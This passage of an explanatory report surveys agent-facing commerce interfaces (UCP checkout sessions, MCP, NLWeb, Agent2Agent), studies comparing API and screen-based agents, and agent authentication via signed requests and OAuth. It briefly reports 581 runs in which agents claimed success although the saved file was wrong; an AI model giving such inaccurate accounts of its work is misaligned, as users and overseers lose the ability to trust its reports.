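  "buyer": { "email": "ana@example.com" },
  "fulfillment": { ... } }
```

```
{ "id": "chk_81", "status": "ready_for_complete", "currency": "USD",
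  "totals": [ { "type": "subtotal",    "amount": 6400 },
              { "type": "fulfillment", "amount":  599 },
              { "type": "tax",         "amount":  560 },
              { "type": "total",       "amount": 7559 } ] }
```

Now the user looks at the order and presses the button, and the assistant completes the session:

```
POST https://shop.example/ucp/v1/checkout-sessions/chk_81/complete
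Idempotency-Key: 7d0e-41c9

{ "payment": { "instruments": [ { "type": "card", "credential": { ... } } ] } }
```

```
{ "id": "chk_81", "status": "completed", "order": { "id": "ord_5512" } }
```

The shop calculates every price, and the assistant isn't allowed to substitute its own total. An update replaces the whole session, so if an assistant is buying two products and sends back only one, it drops the other. In the payment company Adyen's version, the assistant exchanges the card details for a single-use token before the last request.

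An agent can make the same purchase over MCP. Shopify's `create_checkout` tool takes a list of items or an existing basket and returns the same session in structured form.

### Showing the order before paying

The session also serves as a preview, since the user can see shipping and tax before paying. UCP's *Checkout Capability* requires the user to place the order on a trusted screen, unless both sides support signed mandates from AP2, a separate standard for proving that the user authorised the payment. The screen has to be "deterministic", meaning that ordinary software draws it from the shop's data. A model summarising the order might leave out the shipping charge or the keyboard's German layout.

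The same concern applies to warnings. A shop selling nut butter can mark its allergen notice as a "disclosure". The assistant must then show the notice beside the product, without hiding it or letting it disappear. If it can't, it must send the buyer to the shop's own page.

Too many confirmations would defeat the purpose of having an agent. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) found that adding confirmations made agents take more steps, but its tests didn't measure how many mistakes they prevented. People who have to approve everything will probably also stop reading what they approve. It makes sense to require confirmation only for steps that are hard to undo, such as paying, deleting an account or sending a message. MCP lets a service label its tools as read-only or destructive, and the agent's software can use these labels to determine when to ask for confirmation.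 However, the service writes the labels itself, so a dishonest service can label a destructive tool as read-only.

A preview also has to stay true until the purchase. A shop can hold the quoted price for a fixed time, or have the assistant send back the total the user saw and refuse the order if that total has changed. UCP sessions expire after six hours unless the shop chooses another limit, which limits how old a quote can be.

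### When something goes wrong

An agent can learn almost nothing from "Error 400". In the exchange above, the error named the missing field, gave its position in the session and marked the problem as "recoverable", so the assistant could fix it without asking the user. UCP has two categories for problems that need a person. In one, the shop needs information that its API can't collect, such as a delivery slot. In the other, the shop requires the buyer's approval, for example for orders over $500. In both cases the assistant passes on the link in `continue_url`, and the buyer finishes on the shop's website. A fourth category is for sessions that the agent can't fix, for example because everything in the basket has sold out.

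The assistant should fix recoverable problems first. If the phone number has the wrong format and the buyer also has to pick a delivery slot, the assistant corrects the number, sends the update and reads the new reply before involving her. Otherwise she may arrive at a form with errors the assistant could have fixed.

Some mistakes look like valid orders. Suppose a supplier sells screws by the kilogram, and an agent orders 2.75 pounds because its product data is out of date. If the supplier's software read the number as kilograms, the buyer would get more than twice as much as she wanted. Under UCP, the supplier may convert the order to 1.25 kg and attach a warning, or reject it with an error that names the correct unit, but it may not reinterpret the number silently.

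The standard remedy for a lost payment confirmation is a request key (`Idempotency-Key` in the example). The agent's software generates a random key for the purchase, saves it and sends it with the request. The shop stores the key with the result. If the request arrives again with the same key, the shop returns the stored result instead of charging the card again. If the key arrives with different contents, a UCP shop refuses the request with error 409, since the agent has presumably mixed up two purchases.

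A retry must reuse the original key, or the shop will treat it as a new purchase. That is a good reason to have ordinary software manage the key, because a model may invent a new one each time it writes a call. UCP also has a session state called `complete_in_progress`. During it, the assistant may check the session's status but must not start another completion. It also must not assume that a cancellation has worked until the shop reports the session as cancelled, because the order may go through first.

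These measures work only within a single session. An agent that forgets its first order and opens a second session will get a new key and can buy a second keyboard. The shop could ask about an identical order placed ten minutes after the first, but some customers do want two.

### How much should one tool do?

A service can offer many small tools, each equivalent to a click or a database change, or a few large ones that match what users want to get done. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) shows the difference with two releases of QGIS, a mapping program. The task was to colour countries by GDP in bands of equal width. In the older release, an agent had to build eleven bands through a long series of calls, and it failed after 33 turns. The newer release has an operation that creates all the bands from a given width, and the same agent finished in 11 turns.

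Schultze and colleagues point out that large tools break down when a user wants something the developer didn't foresee. For example, a `return_item` tool can't help a customer who wants to keep a keyboard and get a partial refund for a loose key. Small tools could handle this request, but they are slower and give little guidance on which order of steps is safe.

Large tools can be safer because the service can check everything in one place. If returning an item and refunding it are separate tools, an agent may stop between them, or issue the refund without the return. With one tool, the shop's code can make sure that both happen or neither does. But a tool called `buy_cheapest_keyboard` would be too large, since it would spend the money before anyone had seen the total. The UCP checkout is a reasonable compromise because it handles prices, tax and stock in a few large steps and keeps the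 step that spends money separate.

The agent also needs a way to check its work. Wu and colleagues found 581 runs in which an agent reported success but the saved file was wrong. Most of these agents had looked at the result and missed the mistake, so better tools would not have prevented every failure. In some cases, though, the software let an agent change a setting but gave it no direct way to read the setting back. A shop that lets agents change an address should also let them read the saved address.

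### Following the order

After the purchase, the agent may need to know when the keyboard ships. Under UCP, the assistant's profile can contain an address to which the shop sends updates, so the agent doesn't have to ask every hour and waste most of those requests. The shop signs the updates so that a stranger can't falsely report a parcel as delivered.

Agent2Agent suits longer, less predictable jobs, such as having a travel firm's agent plan a trip for twelve people. The user's agent sends a message describing the job. The firm's agent opens a task with its own number and reports its state, which may be working, waiting for input, completed or failed. It can ask an hour later whether two guests would share a room. The finished itinerary arrives as an "artifact", the protocol's word for a task's output.

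With Agent2Agent, the user's agent doesn't choose the individual functions and may not even know what they are. This makes the protocol flexible, but the same request may produce different results on different days. That is fine for an itinerary but a problem for a bill, so the checkout logic has to be deterministic even when a shop offers UCP through Agent2Agent.

### What researchers asked for

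In June 2025, before UCP existed, Lù and colleagues argued that researchers were putting too much effort into teaching agents to use pages made for people. A page's code can exceed a million tokens (the word fragments that models read). At $2 per million tokens, a 20-step task could therefore cost about $40. That is an extreme case at the prices of the time, but agents waste tokens on ordinary pages too.

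They proposed an "agentic web interface" and set six requirements for it. It should follow a common standard, keep the user in control, be safe, give agents only the information they need, be cheap to host, and be easy for developers to adopt. They built no prototype and left the details to others. The table compares the later designs and MCP against these requirements.

| Requirement | MCP | WebMCP and VOIX | NLWeb | Agent2Agent | UCP |
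|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard | For messages; each service invents its tools | For declaring tools; each page invents its own | One question address and a shared vocabulary | For agent cards and tasks; each agent describes its skills | For messages and for shopping functions |
| User in control | Depends on the agent's software | User can watch the page and take over | Mostly reading, so little to stop | A task can pause for input | User places the order or signs a mandate |
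| Safety | Labels for destructive tools, written by the service | Agent needs only what the page declares | Can't buy or delete, but answers may mislead | Service keeps its own tools out of reach | Request keys, signatures, separate payment step |
| Right amount of information | Compact results, but long tool lists | Tools for the current page | Matching items only | Results without the steps behind them | Named fields from the shared capabilities |
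| Cheap to host | A server, but no pages to display | Page must still load; user's side runs the model | Site may run a model for each question | Service runs an agent of its own | Ordinary requests; no model needed |
| Easy to adopt | Can wrap an existing API | A little code beside existing buttons | Reuses product data made for search engines | Needs a working agent | Many schemas, unless a host does the work |

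UCP comes closest to matching the list, but only because its scope is so narrow. A standard can define exactly what a checkout contains because shops have been building checkouts for thirty years. Nobody could write an equally exact standard for everything websites do, so MCP has to be looser to work with all of them.

Lù and colleagues doubted that MCP would be enough, partly because its messages don't keep track of state. In their example, an agent that has fetched a list of white shoes must request the whole list again to sort it by price. This objection looks weaker now, because a server can store the list and give the agent a number for it. A UCP shop stores a basket under the session's number in the same way, and this also works over MCP.

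They also suggested a queue that would limit how many agents use a site at once, so that human visitors don't have to wait. UCP has a simpler method, in which a busy shop can refuse a request and tell the agent how many seconds to wait before trying again.

### Could agents manage without a new interface?

Gao thinks that people and agents should share one interface, and that many failures come from the way pages are built. For example, a menu may show its choices only after a click, or a message may vanish before the agent has read it. Gao's design system, Affora, keeps this information permanently in the page's code and lets designers choose the look. On Gao's own test pages, agents completed 46 of 60 attempts before the changes and all 60 afterwards. Adding only the kind of labels that screen readers use made no difference (45 of 60), so advising developers to "make the page accessible"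 is not enough. Agents using WebMCP-style tools also succeeded every time, but on a somewhat different set of tasks.

The results on other people's software were mixed. In one set of office pages, success on items hidden behind unhelpful labels rose from 23% to 64%, but success hardly changed in two other applications. Gao used small and mid-sized models, and stronger ones may need less help. The best argument for a shared page may be supervision, since a person can see what the agent has done where she would look anyway. Gao suggests that an agent could still act through tools while the page displays the outcome.

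*LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) goes further and requires no extra work from developers. Windows already gives screen readers the role, name, value and position of most buttons and text fields. LUMOS turns this information into a short list for the model, which picks one action at a time, and asks the user to confirm risky steps such as sending an email. The paper presents a working prototype and an evaluation plan, but no full results. The method is limited by the quality of these labels, which developers often neglect.

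Existing APIs are another candidate. For a single service with a complete and well-documented API, a new interface may add little, and a thin MCP server on top could be enough. UCP's main form is an ordinary web API whose fields many companies have agreed on. Lù and colleagues object that APIs usually offer less than the website does, and that an agent with a powerful key to an internal API may bypass password prompts and other checks. Each owner can fix these faults in its own API, but 1,000 shops with 1,000 different APIs would have to agree on a common interface.

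In October 2026, Wu and colleagues described ANIS, a system that generates the interface from the software. ANIS queries a running desktop program for its operations, and a language model writes a command for each. ANIS then runs the command, saves and reopens the file, and keeps the command only if the change is still there. Where possible, it adds a second command that reads the changed value back. Later it looks for command sequences that agents use in at least three requests and combines the useful ones into larger tools. Generating the basic commands takes 17 to 36 hours per program.

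One model solved 74.5% of 368 tasks in eight programs with ANIS, compared with 68.5% with the programs' own developer interfaces, and used about a quarter as many tokens. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts worked, so these figures overstate how often a single try would succeed. In FreeCAD, a design program, the success rate fell from 96.8% to 77.4% with ANIS. Some FreeCAD operations work only after others have run, and ANIS had discarded commands that it couldn't run on their own.

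The method would be harder to apply to a shop. ANIS learns what a command does by trying it, which is harmless in a map file but would place real orders on a live website. A shop could let such a system try commands on a mock copy of its service, then check the generated tools before letting customers' agents use them.

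## Do agents work better through an API than through a screen?

Agents usually finish sooner and cost less when they use an API or typed commands instead of a graphical interface. In several studies, however, they made more mistakes, mostly because the API lacked a function that the task needed.

### Four test shops

The most detailed comparison for shopping comes from the University of Mannheim. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, used WebMall, a set of four simulated shops that sell computer parts and other electronics. The shops hold 4,421 offers copied from real websites. Agents had 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a certain processor, finding the cheapest white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage, or putting a product in the basket and paying for it. They could reach the shops in four ways:

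- Through web pages, an agent read a text outline of each page, clicked links and filled in forms. It saw no screenshots, because they had lowered its scores in earlier tests.
- Through MCP, it called each shop's own tools for searching, filling the basket and checking out. Every shop had its own tool names and reply format.
- Through NLWeb, it sent each shop a question in plain language, and all four shops replied in one shared format. It bought the goods with MCP tools.
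- Through a pre-built search index, it searched stored copies of all four shops' pages at once, and called ready-made functions to buy. This method is known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Most tasks ask for a list of offers, so an answer can be partly right. Suppose four offers match a request, and an agent returns five links, three of them correct. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 3/5. Its recall, the share of right answers that it found, is 3/4. F1 combines the two:

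F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

The completion rate is stricter. It counts a search task only if the agent returned exactly the right list, so this answer would score zero. The table shows averages over four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Interface | Completion | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
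| Web pages | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |
| Pre-built search index | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |

The agent that used web pages took an average of 23 steps per task, including navigation and form-filling. The MCP and NLWeb agents sent four to six searches and needed four of them to search each shop once. An agent with the index could search all four shops at once and use its remaining searches to refine the query.

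The gain in accuracy depended on the kind of task. These are F1 scores:

| Kind of task | Web pages | MCP | NLWeb | Search index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a specific product | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Meeting a vague request | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Finding the cheapest offer | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Filling the basket and paying | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

For specific products and for purchases, all three alternatives clearly beat web pages. For vague requests, such as one for a compact keyboard for working away from home with a laptop, web pages did slightly better than MCP and the index. With only 19 vague tasks, these differences may be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that MCP helps with such requests.

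Many of the remaining mistakes had little to do with the interface. Steiner and colleagues examined the wrong products that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 returned through MCP, NLWeb and the index. About a quarter were roughly what the user wanted but failed one requirement, such as the memory size. Agents looking for compact keyboards often returned full-sized ones, and some read "more than" as "equal to". When a purchase failed, the agent had usually picked the wrong variant and then bought it without trouble. Steiner and colleagues suggest a simple check of prices and attributes before the agent answers. A program could do this easily with an API's labelled fields.

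### Interface or search engine?

The experiment changed the search engine as well as the interface. The agent on web pages used each shop's own search box, while the other three agents used a newer kind of search that matches products by meaning as well as by wording. Some of the gain in F1 may therefore come from the search engine. A shop could use the newer search in its ordinary search box, but Steiner and colleagues didn't test that combination.

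MCP and NLWeb can be compared more directly because both used the newer search. They differed mainly in how the agent asked and how the shops formatted their replies. Their F1 scores were almost the same, but NLWeb needed only about half as many tokens because its shops shared a reply format.

Agents did better through MCP than on web pages on average, but not with every model. With the four kinds of task weighted by their size, GPT-5 completed about 70% of tasks on web pages, 73% through MCP or NLWeb, and 79% with the index. GPT-4.1 completed about 55% on web pages and only 49% through MCP.

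### More accurate, if the functions exist

The MCP tools in WebMall covered searching, the basket and checkout, which was all the tasks required. In *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the tools often did not cover everything the tasks required. *MCPWorld* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten desktop programs, including a code editor, a flashcard program and a 3D modelling package. The model completed 71% of them with a mouse and keyboard, 53% with MCP tools alone, and 75% with both.

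Missing functions caused 48% of the failures when the agent had only tools. If it had completed all of those tasks, its success rate would have been about 76%, slightly above that of the agent using the screen, though some would surely have failed for other reasons. The comparison also slightly favoured the screen agent, because it could run typed commands as well. On the 45 tasks that take a person more than ten steps, the agent with tools succeeded on 40% and the screen agent on 36%, a difference of two tasks.

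*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of missing functions. It compared screen control with a command line, where an agent types text commands and reads text replies, on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. The command-line agents had to use ready-made commands from CLI-Anything, a toolkit that packages a program's operations as commands, and couldn't write their own code to edit the files.

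The best screen agent, running GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent completed 48.2%, but it ran the newer GPT-5.5. A command-line agent running GPT-5.4 completed 24.3%, so comparing the two best agents understates how much worse agents did on the command line.

One task was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity, a sound editor. Agents using the screen did it through the ordinary menus, but the toolkit had no reliable way to create the labels. Another task was to draw a four-page diagram in draw.io. The toolkit could create pages, shapes and connecting lines directly, while agents using the screen ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

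Zhou and colleagues found that the commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the verifiers' individual checks. When they had an AI coding agent add missing commands and repair faulty ones, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They acknowledge that 69.3% is an upper bound, since the coding agent worked from the same checks that scored the tasks. The rise is still good evidence that missing commands caused much of the shortfall. They didn't cause all of it, because the command-line agent remained well behind on spreadsheets (42% versus 61%) and in the web browser (35% versus 88%).

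An agent that can write its own code depends less on ready-made functions. Wei and colleagues compared the command line with the screen on 343 tasks that they judged suitable for a command line, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. On the command line, the agent could combine CLI-Anything's commands with ordinary system commands and programs it wrote itself. It completed 67.2% of the tasks this way, compared with 73.0% on the screen. In the stricter test by Zhou and colleagues, the same model completed only 25.2% on the command line. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks only partly overlap.

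Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison within one study, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. They work at ServiceNow, which sells software for handling IT requests, and tested agents on its platform, on GitLab (for software projects) and on ERPNext (for running a business). Four models attempted 729 tasks in three ways. They completed 33% to 39% of the tasks with off-the-shelf MCP tools, 69% to 80% on web pages, and 73% to 79% when they wrote their own code to call the platforms' existing APIs.

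Three of the four models scored within about a point overall whether they used web pages or wrote their own code. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better with code (77.5% versus 68.9%). On GitLab, every model did better with web pages. The result therefore supports using existing APIs over a poor set of tools, but it doesn't show that APIs are generally more accurate than web pages.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate phones by typing commands through Android's debugging tool. The best of these agents completed 71.8% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a set of 116 everyday phone tasks, and 51.9% in the harder MobileWorld. The best screen agent in the paper's own tests scored 69.3% and 43.2%. But the command-line agent used Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models of its time, while the screen agents used small models with at most 32 billion parameters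 (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The stronger model may account for the whole lead. Another screen agent reportedly scored 77.6% on AndroidWorld, but Gu and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score because the agent's test software isn't public.

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, November 2026) provides the most closely matched comparison of the two routes. Aggarwal and Welleck built software that lets an agent navigate simulated buildings and mark objects in 3D scans and videos. They ran the same model through a graphical interface and through a text API that offered the same operations. The scores were within four points of each other on all four kinds of task, and the model scored higher through the graphical interface on two.

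Both routes had identical functions, so this is a better test of the interface itself than most of the others. But the tasks are very different from shopping or office work, and because they all depend on looking at a scene, they may suit an agent used to reading screens. Aggarwal and Welleck also built the screens for an agent to operate, which few companies do.

They cite two other works from 2026 as evidence that screen control is catching up. They say that in their own *Programming with Pixels*, the gap between screen-only agents and agents with some API access narrowed from one generation of Claude models to the next, and that in NeoCognition's *ApprenticeBench*, the strongest agents did as well or better on the screen. The trend is plausible, since AI companies have trained their models heavily on screen control. But the Mannheim results don't show it, because the newer GPT-5 gained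 more from MCP than GPT-4.1 did.

| Study | Tasks | Screen or web pages | API, tools or commands | Same model on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner and colleagues | 91 in test shops | 57% | 62% (MCP), 64% (NLWeb) | Yes |
| Yan and colleagues | 201 on a desktop | 71% | 53% | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues | 343 on a desktop | 73% | 67% | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | 440 on a desktop | 59% | 48%, or 69% after repair | No |
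| Gu and colleagues | 116 on a phone (AndroidWorld) | 69% | 72% | No |
| Bechard and colleagues | 729 in office systems | 69–80% | 33–39% (MCP tools), 73–79% (own code) | Yes |

Missing functions explain most of the disagreement in this table. APIs did worst when the tool set left out part of the work, and better when the tools were complete or the agent could write code to fill the gaps. Even then, their advantage over a screen is modest. The claim that APIs make agents more accurate holds best for precise requests to a service whose tools cover the whole job, as in much of shopping. It is weakest for vague requests and for tasks that depend on seeing the result.

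### Cheaper and faster, with some exceptions

The evidence on time is much more consistent. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 141 seconds per task on the command line and 622 seconds on the screen. The best agents in the study by Zhou and colleagues took 188 and 456 seconds, respectively. Steiner and colleagues measured about a minute per task for MCP and nearly five minutes for web pages. An API removes many of the rounds of looking and clicking that a screen requires.

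A screen agent also works faster when it knows the program better. Zhou and colleagues gave a screen agent written instructions that named the menus and the order of steps for 176 tasks. Its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, while its success rate barely changed (59.7% to 60.2%). Changing the model made a bigger difference in tests by Wei and colleagues, where GPT-5.4 needed 288 seconds on the screen, less than half the time Claude Sonnet 4.6 took.

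Costs differ more between interfaces than task times do. Bechard and colleagues found that agents cost two to eight times as much per task when they used web pages as when they wrote their own code, depending on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average cost per task was $3.29 with web pages, $0.56 with code and $0.51 with MCP tools.

The agent using MCP tools had the lowest average cost in that comparison, but it failed two tasks out of three. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives the cost per completed task, which was about $4.56 on web pages, $1.55 with MCP tools and $0.77 with code. With GPT-5.4, it was about $0.59 on web pages or with MCP tools, and $0.26 with code. Finishing the failed tasks would add to the cost of using the tools.

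An API doesn't always save tokens either. When GPT-5 mini filled baskets and paid in the Mannheim shops, it used about 289,000 tokens per task through MCP and 149,000 on web pages. The agents often searched several times to turn a product's web address into the identifier that the basket tool required. A tool that accepted the web address would have avoided this.

A cheaper model sometimes saves more money than a better interface. In the Mannheim experiment, GPT-5 mini cost $0.08 per task using web pages, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost $0.71 using MCP. Claude was more accurate, but by less than the roughly ninefold difference in cost. The time an API saves is also less noticeable when an agent works overnight than when the user is waiting for an answer.

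All these figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the interface, which Steiner and colleagues mention as a reason shops may not offer one. A search index needs no work from the shop, but the shop must permit copying of its pages, or at least not block it, and the index's prices are only as recent as the last copy.

With these exceptions, there is good evidence that APIs make agents cheaper and faster. The API agent was faster in every study that timed both approaches, including those in which it was less accurate.

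### What an API can't reach

The third claim, that an API lets agents do everything a person can, is false for most of the software in these studies. The agents in MCPWorld ran into missing functions in nearly a quarter of all tasks. Zhou and colleagues found even lower coverage for CLI-Anything, 37.6%, though this is a percentage of individual checks, not of a program's features. A program might have hundreds of features that no task touched.

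Bechard and colleagues describe how three agents handled a simple office request to order an iPad Pro from a company's ServiceNow catalogue. The agent with MCP tools found the iPad, but none of its 83 tools could place the order. It filed a support ticket instead, which counted as a failure. The agent that used web pages reached the right page but got confused by its layout and never completed the order. The agent that wrote code made several faulty requests, read the error messages and eventually ordered the iPad.

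A long list of tools doesn't guarantee good coverage. With those 83 tools, the models completed between 12% and 19% of the ServiceNow tasks. ERPNext's server had only seven, but these could create, read, change or delete any type of record, and the models completed between 56% and 63% of the tasks. The platforms and tasks differ, so the number of tools isn't the only possible reason for the gap. But a few general tools can cover unforeseen requests that dozens of narrow ones may not. General tools also let an agent do more damage. With ERPNext's, for example, an agent could delete any type of record by mistake.

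Gu and colleagues measured how many phone tasks typed commands could solve in principle. With a language model's help, they worked out a solution for each task where they could find one, and three outside professionals reviewed the solutions. Commands could solve 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks. The rest included copying out a photographed receipt, drawing freehand and taking a picture. Some information, such as the total of a shopping basket, was available only on an app's screen.

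These figures are probably higher than an outside agent could expect from real services. Android's debugging tool gave the agents direct access to files and databases on the phone, and for MobileWorld they could also query the databases behind the test services, which a real shop wouldn't let a customer's agent do.

An API can also reach things that a screen can't. Gu and colleagues had a language model write 45 kinds of task that are awkward on a phone's screen, such as deleting every file of one type, adding up a month's expenses by category, or finding out whether anyone sent a text during yesterday's meetings. Three phone users checked the tasks. Command-line agents completed 61% to 69% of them, and screen agents completed 22% to 33%. The size of the gap means little, because the researchers chose the tasks to favour the command line and the models were again unequal. But people might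 well ask for these tasks, and ordinary tests leave them out because their designers started from what a screen can show.

An agent does best with both an API and a screen, since each reaches things the other misses. In MCPWorld, the advantage was clearest on the longest tasks, where the agent with both succeeded in 51%, compared with 36% with the screen alone and 40% with tools alone. According to Bechard and colleagues, *Beyond Browsing*, by Song and colleagues, also found that agents with APIs beat agents that only browsed, and that agents with both did best. An agent buying a keyboard could search and pay through the shop's API, and open the product page to check the layout in a photograph.

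## How does a service know which agent is calling, and for whom?

When a request reaches the keyboard shop, the shop may want to know four things: whether a person or a program sent it, which company's agent it is, which customer the agent works for, and what that customer has allowed it to do. One answer doesn't settle the others, so the shop may be certain that a request came from a well-known assistant without knowing whether Ana, the customer, asked for it. The shop doesn't always need all four answers. It can give an agent prices without knowing which customer the agent works for, but it needs to know the customer before it cancels an order.

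A password proves only that the sender knows it. If Ana gives hers to an agent, the shop can't tell the agent from Ana, and the agent can do everything she can, including changing the password. To shut the agent out, she has to change the password, which also locks out any other program she gave it to.

A browser's description of itself is even weaker evidence. Every browser sends a line of text called the User-Agent, which might name Chrome and Windows, but any program can send the same line. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that even an honest agent working through Chrome may have to call itself Chrome so that pages display properly, and then the site can't recognise it as an agent.

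Many sites therefore identify agents by IP address, the number assigned to the connection a request comes from. But agents often run on rented servers, whose addresses have had other users before and may have several at once. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) explains that an operator that moves to new servers loses whatever reputation it had built up. An agent could instead agree on a secret with each site, but this is impractical if it visits thousands of them.

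### Signing a request

Meunier works at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their proposal is the main document of Web Bot Auth, a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal relies on a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign requests. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

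The operator first publishes its public key on its own website, at `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. Whenever the agent sends a request, its software signs chosen parts of it and adds three lines:

```
GET /products?query=keyboard HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@target-uri" "signature-agent";key="sig");
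                 created=1793000000;expires=1793000300;
                 keyid="poqk...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:c2lnbmF0...:
```

The first added line gives the address where the shop can find the key. The second lists the signed parts, which here are the type of request, the full address requested and the agent's address. It also identifies the key and sets the signature to expire after five minutes. The third line is the signature.

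The shop fetches the key file from assistant.example, unless it has a recent copy, and uses the key with the matching name to check the signature. The check fails if somebody has altered a signed part of the request or used a different private key. If it succeeds, the shop can log, limit or block assistant.example, as it now does with IP addresses. The operator can replace its keys and the shop will still recognise it, because the shop identifies it by its address.

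However, anyone can host someone else's public key on their own site, as Jonathan Hoyland warned at a November meeting, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). The current draft requires a shop to look up the address and the key together, not the key alone. It also recommends that the operator sign the key file with the private key matching each public key in it, which someone who copied only the public keys can't do.

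At the same meeting, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked the group to define the problem before choosing a solution. The work has since fallen behind schedule. The group's charter, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set April 2026 for submitting finished specifications, but the group posted its first official version of the draft only in September. The draft may still change, although Cloudflare already recognises signed agents.

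### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a web address and send correctly signed requests the same day.

The minimum signature is also quite loose, because it covers only the shop's address and the agent's own. Anyone who gets hold of such a request can reuse its signature for a different request to the same shop until the signature expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. The example above covers more, but not the body of the request, which in a purchase would contain the product and the quantity. The operator can add a signed fingerprint of the body. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most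 automated requests only fetch pages, but an agent that buys things should include it.

If a thief steals the private key, all the operator can do is remove the matching public key from its file. Shops with a saved copy of the file will accept the stolen key until they refresh their copy, which could take a day with the settings in the draft's example. Short-lived signatures don't help, since the thief can make new ones.

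The charter limits the work to sites that mainly serve people. It covers agents that visit those sites for a user, but excludes APIs, interfaces between agents, and the user's identity. A shop could check the same kind of signature on its API, but it would still not know whom the agent was working for.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol covers more of what a shop needs. Visa launched it in October 2025, using the same kind of signed request. According to Apify's *Agentic commerce and the AI economy stack*, agents use it to identify themselves and to buy for consumers with verified stand-ins for card numbers. It runs within Visa's existing network, so shops keep the fraud warnings they already get. Apify sells automation tools and has an interest in agents being able to pay, and its article gives no figures for how many shops accept the protocol. (The signed mandates that prove what a user agreed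 to buy are a separate matter.)

### Access that runs out

Services already have a good way to let one program act for one user. It is called delegated access, and the usual standard for it is OAuth. Suppose Ana wants her assistant to check on her keyboard order and prepare new ones. The assistant sends her to the shop's own login page, so it never sees her password. The shop lists the permissions that the assistant has asked for, and Ana agrees. The shop then passes the assistant a one-time code, which it exchanges for an access token. The token might contain this:

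```
{ "iss": "https://shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-4410",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example" },
  "scope": "orders:read checkout:prepare",
  "iat": 1793000000,
  "exp": 1793003600 }
```

The shop issued this token (`iss`) for Ana's account (`sub`), and the assistant is acting for her (`act`). It may read orders and prepare a checkout but can't change her password, and the token expires after an hour. The assistant sends the token with each request, and the shop's software refuses any request outside `scope`, regardless of the model's output.

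An assistant that watches a parcel all week needs access for longer than an hour, so the shop may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant exchanges for new access tokens. When Ana removes the assistant in her account settings, the shop stops accepting the refresh token. The current access token may still work until it expires, unless the shop checks every token against a list of withdrawn ones. This check adds a lookup to each request, so shops could reserve it for risky actions.

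Delegated access has two weaknesses when agents use it. First, ordinary tokens often grant broad permissions, such as reading and sending all mail, because people won't study a long list of narrower ones. Second, a token shows that the user gave the agent access, but not that she wanted a particular action. Google had this second concern about Workspace.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues propose extending OAuth. Besides the token that identifies the user, they would add one that describes the agent and a third that links the two and records what the user has delegated. They would also turn a user's plain-language instructions into fixed permissions that software can enforce and people can inspect. This translation needs care, because "Sort out my returns" could mean one parcel or all of them, and a model that misreads it will produce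 precise permissions for the wrong task.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also proposes identifiers for individual agents, with information such as certifications attached. Suppose an assistant company runs a million agents behind one web address and one of them floods the shop with orders. If the shop can check only a company-wide signature, it has to block all of the agents or none. If each agent has its own identifier, the shop could block just that one and report it to the company.

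Services have so far adopted mainly the parts closest to existing practice. MCP uses OAuth to admit agents to remote servers. The Web Bot Auth draft allows an agent's keys to be found through the description file that some OAuth programs publish about themselves, so one address can identify an agent in both systems. The newer parts are further behind. Meunier and Major leave delegation to later documents. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a June draft, proposes a standard card of facts about an agent. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, the American standards agency NIST was still reviewing comments on its project on agent identity and authorisation.

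### Testing for a language model

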